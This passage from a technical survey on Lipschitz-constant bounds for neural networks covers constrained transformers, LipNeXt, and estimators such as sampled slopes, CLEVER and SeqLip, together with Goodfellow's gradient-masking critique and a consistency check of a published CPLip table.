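In practice, a normalisation layer limits the size of the tokens. The most common kind, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Its output has bounded length for any input, so the attention layer that follows has a finite Lipschitz constant.

But LayerNorm by itself has no finite Lipschitz constant. *LipsFormer* (2023) points out that its slope goes to infinity as the standard deviation goes to zero. For example, LayerNorm turns the token (ε, −ε) into (1, −1) and the token (−ε, ε) into (−1, 1), so it multiplies their distance by 1/ε. Software usually adds a small number to the variance, often 10⁻⁵, which limits the slope to about 316. A local bound can be smaller, because the slope is at most 1 divided by the standard deviation. If every token's standard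 deviation stays above 0.5 in the region, the slope is at most 2.

Each attention layer and each of the small feedforward networks between them also has a residual connection, so it computes x + g(x). A simple bound on the Lipschitz constant of x + g(x) is 1 plus the constant of g, so the network's bound doubles at each residual connection even if every g has a constant of 1. GPT-2's smallest version has twelve blocks with two residual connections each, so the bound would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

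With ordinary attention and LayerNorm, the bounds are far worse. If the attention bound is 8,333, as in the BERT example, and the slope of LayerNorm is 316, each block multiplies the overall bound by about 2.6 million, even without the feedforward networks. The bound is then about 10⁷⁷ for 12 blocks and about 10³⁰⁸ for 48.

### Training a transformer with a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture and constrained the weights throughout training. They made four changes to the architecture:

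- They removed all normalisation layers.
- They replaced x + g(x) with a weighted average, (1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·g(x), where N is the number of layers. If g has a constant of 1, so does the average.
- They divided the attention scores by the dimension d of a head instead of the usual √d, and the output by 3. Attention then has a constant of at most 1 for tokens of norm 1 or less.
- They scaled down the activation function so that its steepest slope is 1.

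They also limited the norm of each weight matrix after every training step. Spectral normalisation does this by dividing the matrix by its norm. Their own method, spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks the large singular values. It replaces each singular value σ by σ − ασ³, and then each result τ by τ + ατ³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 0.5 barely changes, to 0.499, while 1.5 falls to 1.32. This can be done with matrix products alone, without computing the singular values.

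The optimiser also affects the bound. Newhouse and colleagues trained two feedforward networks on CIFAR-10, each to about 45% accuracy. The product bound was 15.2 for the network trained with the soft cap and Muon, an optimiser that limits the norm of each weight update. It was 7,618.8 for the network trained with the standard optimiser AdamW and ordinary weight decay.

Their smallest transformers had 2 million parameters and were trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. One with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, though they note that the baseline may not be well tuned.

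The results were much worse for transformers with 145 million parameters, trained to predict the next token of internet text:

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion | 61 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
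| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the transformer lost almost half the accuracy of the ordinary one. Matching the ordinary transformer took four times as much training text and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. If the model has twelve blocks, like the smallest GPT-2, that is a factor of 10²² per block.

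The bound grows so quickly because the attention bound depends on token size, for which the calculation also uses a worst-case bound. Two matrices of norm 16 can enlarge a token 256-fold. Even after averaging with the unchanged input, 24 such steps would allow tokens to grow by a factor of about 10²⁵, and each attention layer's bound includes the growth allowed up to that layer. In a batch of 393,000 real tokens, however, the largest activation was 160. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound is loose and leave tighter methods such as LipSDP to future work.

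This 145-million-parameter model appears to be the largest transformer with dot-product attention that has a published certified global bound. Models with a trillion parameters are about 7,000 times larger. Neither of its bounds is small enough to be useful in practice, and the bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives a certified radius that is effectively zero.

Even the bound of 10 certifies very little. It measures changes by their root mean square (RMS), which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. If every token changes by at most r in this norm, the output scores change by at most 10r in the same norm. But the model scores about 50,000 possible next tokens, so the Euclidean length of the change can be about 2,240r, and the gap between the top two scores can shrink by about 3,170r. When the top token is 100 times as likely as the runner-up, the gap is 4.6, so the bound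 guarantees that the top token stays the same only for r up to about 0.0015. Replacing one word with an unrelated one changes its token by about 1.4, nearly a thousand times as much.

For text, a more natural certificate would state how many words or characters can change without changing the prediction. Brau and colleagues describe a first step toward this by Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who bound each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an edit distance. One run of the network is then enough to certify robustness to a number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

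### Larger models without attention

The largest networks with useful Lipschitz certificates do not use attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes a vision transformer that replaces attention with a shift, which moves some of the channels to neighbouring patches. A shift only rearranges numbers, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this idea to between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Their layers multiply by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths, then shift and multiply by that matrix's transpose. Every layer has a constant of 1, so the product bound for the whole network is 1 at any depth. On ImageNet, LipNeXt raised the share of images certified as correct at a Euclidean radius of 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its guarantee depends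 on how accurately the matrices stay orthogonal.

Theorists are also working on attention with a built-in Lipschitz bound. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for changes to one token while the context stays fixed. For changes to the context, it guarantees only a finite constant that depends on the input range and the depth. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

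## Judging accuracy when the true constant is unknown

Exact solvers stop finishing at around 50 hidden neurons, so researchers judge bounds for larger networks by comparing them with other numbers. For ReLU networks and the Euclidean norm, some of these numbers have a known order:

largest sampled slope ≤ true constant ≤ formal constant ≤ LipSDP bound ≤ product bound

CLEVER, SeqLip with a greedy search, and the norm of the multiplied weight matrices are also popular reference values, but each can be above or below the true constant.

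### Sampled slopes

The largest Jacobian norm found across many sampled inputs is a lower bound on the true constant, provided no input lies at a kink, where software can return a wrong slope. Dividing a certified upper bound by this lower bound gives the largest factor by which the upper bound can exceed the true constant. This factor was 1.05 for LiPopt-4 on the pruned MNIST network and 7.4 for GeoLIP on a network with seven hidden layers.

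The real error may be much smaller than this factor, because sampling can miss the inputs where the network is steepest. In tests where Jordan and Dimakis knew the exact constants, random sampling underestimated them by 33% to 42%.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the lower bound from sampled slopes with the product bound on networks of practical size. For ResNet50, an image classifier with about 50 layers, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about six per layer if spread evenly. Even before training, the product bound was about 10²⁷. The lower bound requires computing a Jacobian with 1,000 × 150,528 entries for each image. Doing this for all 1.2 million ImageNet training images would take almost as much work as training the network, so they used 200,000.

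The largest slope at the training points and the product bound can both be checked on a network small enough to sample densely. For a small classifier trained on two inputs, each between −5 and 5, the largest slope at the training points was 135.8 and the product bound was 389.1. A dense sample of a million points over the whole square gave 144.2, much closer to the training-point figure. The steepest slopes lay near the boundaries between classes, close to training points. A space with 150,528 inputs is too large to sample this densely.

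For ImageNet, they instead computed the slope at a million mixtures of the 1,000 images where a smaller network, ResNet18, was steepest. The slopes rose by less than a factor of two. Adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images also raised the lower bound only slightly.

Khromov and Singh conclude that the sampled value is close to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the largest slope on the data and in its neighbourhood. This is reasonable, but a global certificate needs the largest slope anywhere, and none of these tests included a direct search for inputs where the slope is steep. Most of the gap of 40 orders of magnitude probably comes from looseness in the product bound, though the experiment can't show how much.

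The product bound can also misrepresent how a network changes during training. Khromov and Singh trained a network with 65,536 neurons in its hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals. The largest sampled slope grew 40-fold, but the product bound grew only 10-fold. With 256 neurons, the growth was similar, at 63-fold for the slope and 66-fold for the bound.

### CLEVER

CLEVER tries to make up for the steep inputs that sampling misses. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed it to estimate how large a change must be to turn one class into another. For an image x, its predicted class c and another class j, let g be the score of c minus the score of j. The algorithm then works as follows:

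1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around x, compute the norm of the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value a, and the fitted a is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide g(x) by a. The result, capped at the radius of the ball, is the CLEVER score, an estimate of the certified radius.

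The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent samples converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper bound, as gradient norms do. For almost all the images they tried, the maxima did not differ significantly from the fitted distribution in a standard statistical test.

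The good fit gives only limited support for the estimate, because the test checks the curve where there are data, while the estimate is the curve's endpoint, which usually lies beyond all the data. The theory also doesn't strictly cover ReLU networks. Inside a ball, such a network has finitely many linear pieces, so the gradient norm takes finitely many values. With enough samples, the maximum equals the largest of these values, and no limiting curve of the required kind exists. The good fit is therefore an empirical finding about samples that are small compared with the number of pieces.

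Adversarial examples give a direct check on the estimate. If an attack changes the prediction with a perturbation smaller than the CLEVER score, the score is too high and the estimated Lipschitz constant is too low. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with randomly chosen target classes, this happened for 23% of images, even though the average Euclidean score (0.466) was below the average perturbation (0.595). For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it happened for at most 4% of images.

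CLEVER improved greatly on an older method that applies extreme value theory to the slopes between pairs of points. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, the older method gave an average radius of 8.1, even though attacks succeeded with an average change of 1.8. The slope between two distant points averages over steep and flat stretches, so it is usually well below the maximum.

### Goodfellow's criticism

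Goodfellow (2018) writes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The paper's counterexample rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit before passing it to an ordinary network. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are all zero and CLEVER estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero, even though the network is still about as easy to fool as it was without rounding.

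A true staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. Suppose a function of one input has ramps that take up a millionth of each step. Its Lipschitz constant is a million, but there is a 60% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples miss the ramps and give a slope of 0.

Similar failures can happen by accident. A sigmoid neuron with a very large input has a slope so small that the computer rounds it to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished.

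Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore compute gradients as if the staircase were the identity function. They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, using the second most likely class as the target. The average score fell from 0.142 for the plain network to 0.102 when the input was rounded to 3 bits per colour and to 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither transformation made the network look more robust.

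The reply deals with staircases that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already conceded that removing a known cause could give reasonable estimates. But the substitution estimates the slope of a different function, so for the steep-ramp example it would return 1 instead of a million. The extension paper also proposes a version of CLEVER for smooth activations, which samples second derivatives as well. It gave higher scores than the original for 82% of CIFAR-10 images when the target was the second most likely class, but it still has no guarantee.

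Even without gradient masking, CLEVER's errors go both ways, as they did in the tests of Jordan and Dimakis.

### SeqLip

SeqLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, begins as a valid upper bound. It uses the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, which splits a matrix into a change of direction Vᵀ, a stretch Σ along separate axes, and another change of direction U. In the product formula for the Jacobian, each layer's on/off matrix D_k then sits between U_k and V_(k+1)ᵀ. SeqLip divides each stretch between the two neighbouring layers by taking its square root, and bounds each hidden layer separately by the largest value of

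‖Σ_(k+1)^(1/2) · V_(k+1)ᵀ · D_k · U_k · Σ_k^(1/2)‖

over all combinations of on and off neurons in that layer. The first and last weight matrices have only one hidden layer next to them, so they contribute their whole stretch. The product of these maxima is at least the formal constant and at most the product bound.

With one hidden layer, SeqLip's maximum equals the formal constant, which is 1 for Network A and 2 for Network B. In deeper networks, SeqLip improves on the product bound when the direction that one layer stretches most differs from the one the next layer stretches most. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) reviews an idealised case with very wide layers, independent random directions and one dominant singular value per matrix. In that case, SeqLip is smaller than the product bound by a factor of about π per hidden layer. LipLT can improve on the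 product bound by at most a factor of 2 per hidden layer, and ECLipsE-Fast by at most √2. Luo notes that the directions are not independent in trained networks.

The difficulty is finding the maxima. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ combinations, so for layers of ordinary width SeqLip relies on a greedy search, which can stop too early. Consider

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 3·ReLU(x − 2)

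Suppose a network has one input, x, and three neurons that switch on in order as x increases, adding 2, 2 and −3 to the network's slope. The slope is 0, then 2, then 4, then 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 4. Now suppose a greedy search starts with all neurons off and always switches on the one that most increases the size of the total slope. It picks the third neuron first, giving a slope of −3. Adding either of the others would reduce the size to 1, so the search stops and returns 3, which is below the true constant.

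For this reason Xu and Sivaranjani left SeqLip out of their comparisons. Fazlyab and colleagues included it and found that LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller values. This result is still informative because LipSDP-Neuron's bound is certified. If SeqLip had given the smaller value, that value could have been either a tighter bound or below the true constant.

### The norm of the multiplied weight matrices

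The norm of the product of all the weight matrices, ‖W_K···W_1‖, is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. It is the network's slope when every neuron is on, and there may be no input where that happens. Many papers use it as a lower bound, as Fazlyab and colleagues did when they evaluated LipSDP.

The table compares the yardsticks on Networks A and B and on the earlier dead-neuron example, in which z = ReLU(−1000y) and y = ReLU(1000x):

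| | Network A | Network B | Dead-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Norm of the multiplied weights | 0 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Formal constant | 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Product bound | 2 | 2 | 1,000,000 |

The norm of the multiplied weights never exceeds the formal constant, because "all on" is one of the activation patterns that the formal constant covers. An upper bound that matches this norm therefore equals the formal constant, but it may still be far above the true constant. In the dead-neuron network, LipSDP exactly matches the norm, a supposed lower bound, at a million. The opposite problem occurs in Network A, where LipSDP is exact but looks infinitely loose because the norm is 0.

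Fazlyab and colleagues report that LipSDP-Network, their most elaborate program, almost matched this norm. Its results are not valid upper bounds, so the match doesn't show that the relaxation is tight.

For a given ReLU network, a single linear program can check whether all neurons can be on at once. When they are, each neuron's input is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the program searches for an x that makes all these inputs positive. If it finds one, the norm of the product of the weight matrices is the slope at that x and therefore a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Network B has no such x, because x and −x cannot both be positive. In a tanh network without biases, every neuron has slope 1 at x = 0, so the norm is always a lower bound. With tanh in place of ReLU, Network B becomes 2·tanh(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 2.

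### Dividing by the product bound

The normalised bound measures how much a method improves on the product bound, not how close the method's bound is to the true constant. LipSDP-Neuron's normalised bound is 0.5 for Network A and 1 for the dead-neuron network, where the true constant is 0. The normalised bound can also be 1 when the method's bound is exact. The network that computes 20·ReLU(x) has a product bound of 101 with its original weights and 20 after rescaling. LipSDP-Neuron returns the correct value of 20 in both cases, but its normalised bound rises from 0.2 to 1.

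The normalised bound is even harder to interpret for deeper networks. For seven hidden layers, GeoLIP's bound was tiny compared with the product bound but well above the largest sampled slope. Reporting a sampled lower bound next to the normalised bound would let readers see both differences.

### Checking a published table

Known inequalities can reveal errors even when the true constant is unknown. For example, Xu and Sivaranjani list CPLip values for networks with one hidden layer (which they call two-layer networks because they count the output layer). As noted earlier, these values are below half the product bound, and correct CPLip values cannot be that low.

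A second check doesn't depend on the formula for CPLip. These networks have one output, so by the theorem of Wang and colleagues, LipSDP-Neuron's bound is at most 1.253 times the formal constant. The formal constant is therefore at least the bound divided by 1.253, and CPLip should never be below that value.

| Neurons | Product bound | LipSDP-Neuron | Smallest possible formal constant | CPLip as listed | CPLip, normalised |
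|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.020 | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.469 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 0.952 | 0.775 | 0.618 | 0.432 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 1.433 | 1.207 | 0.963 | 0.660 | 0.46 |
| 80 | 0.875 | 0.737 | 0.588 | 0.403 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.046 | 0.884 | 0.705 | 0.483 | 0.46 |

All five values fail both checks. Up to rounding, each equals a quarter of the sum of the product bound and LipSDP-Neuron's bound. A missing factor of two would produce this if ‖W₂W₁‖ equalled LipSDP-Neuron's bound, as it would if nearly all the weights were positive. The match therefore also supports the earlier suspicion about how the random weights were drawn.

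Doubling the listed values removes CPLip's apparent lead on small networks. With 20 neurons, CPLip's bound becomes 0.938, compared with 0.856 for ECLipsE.
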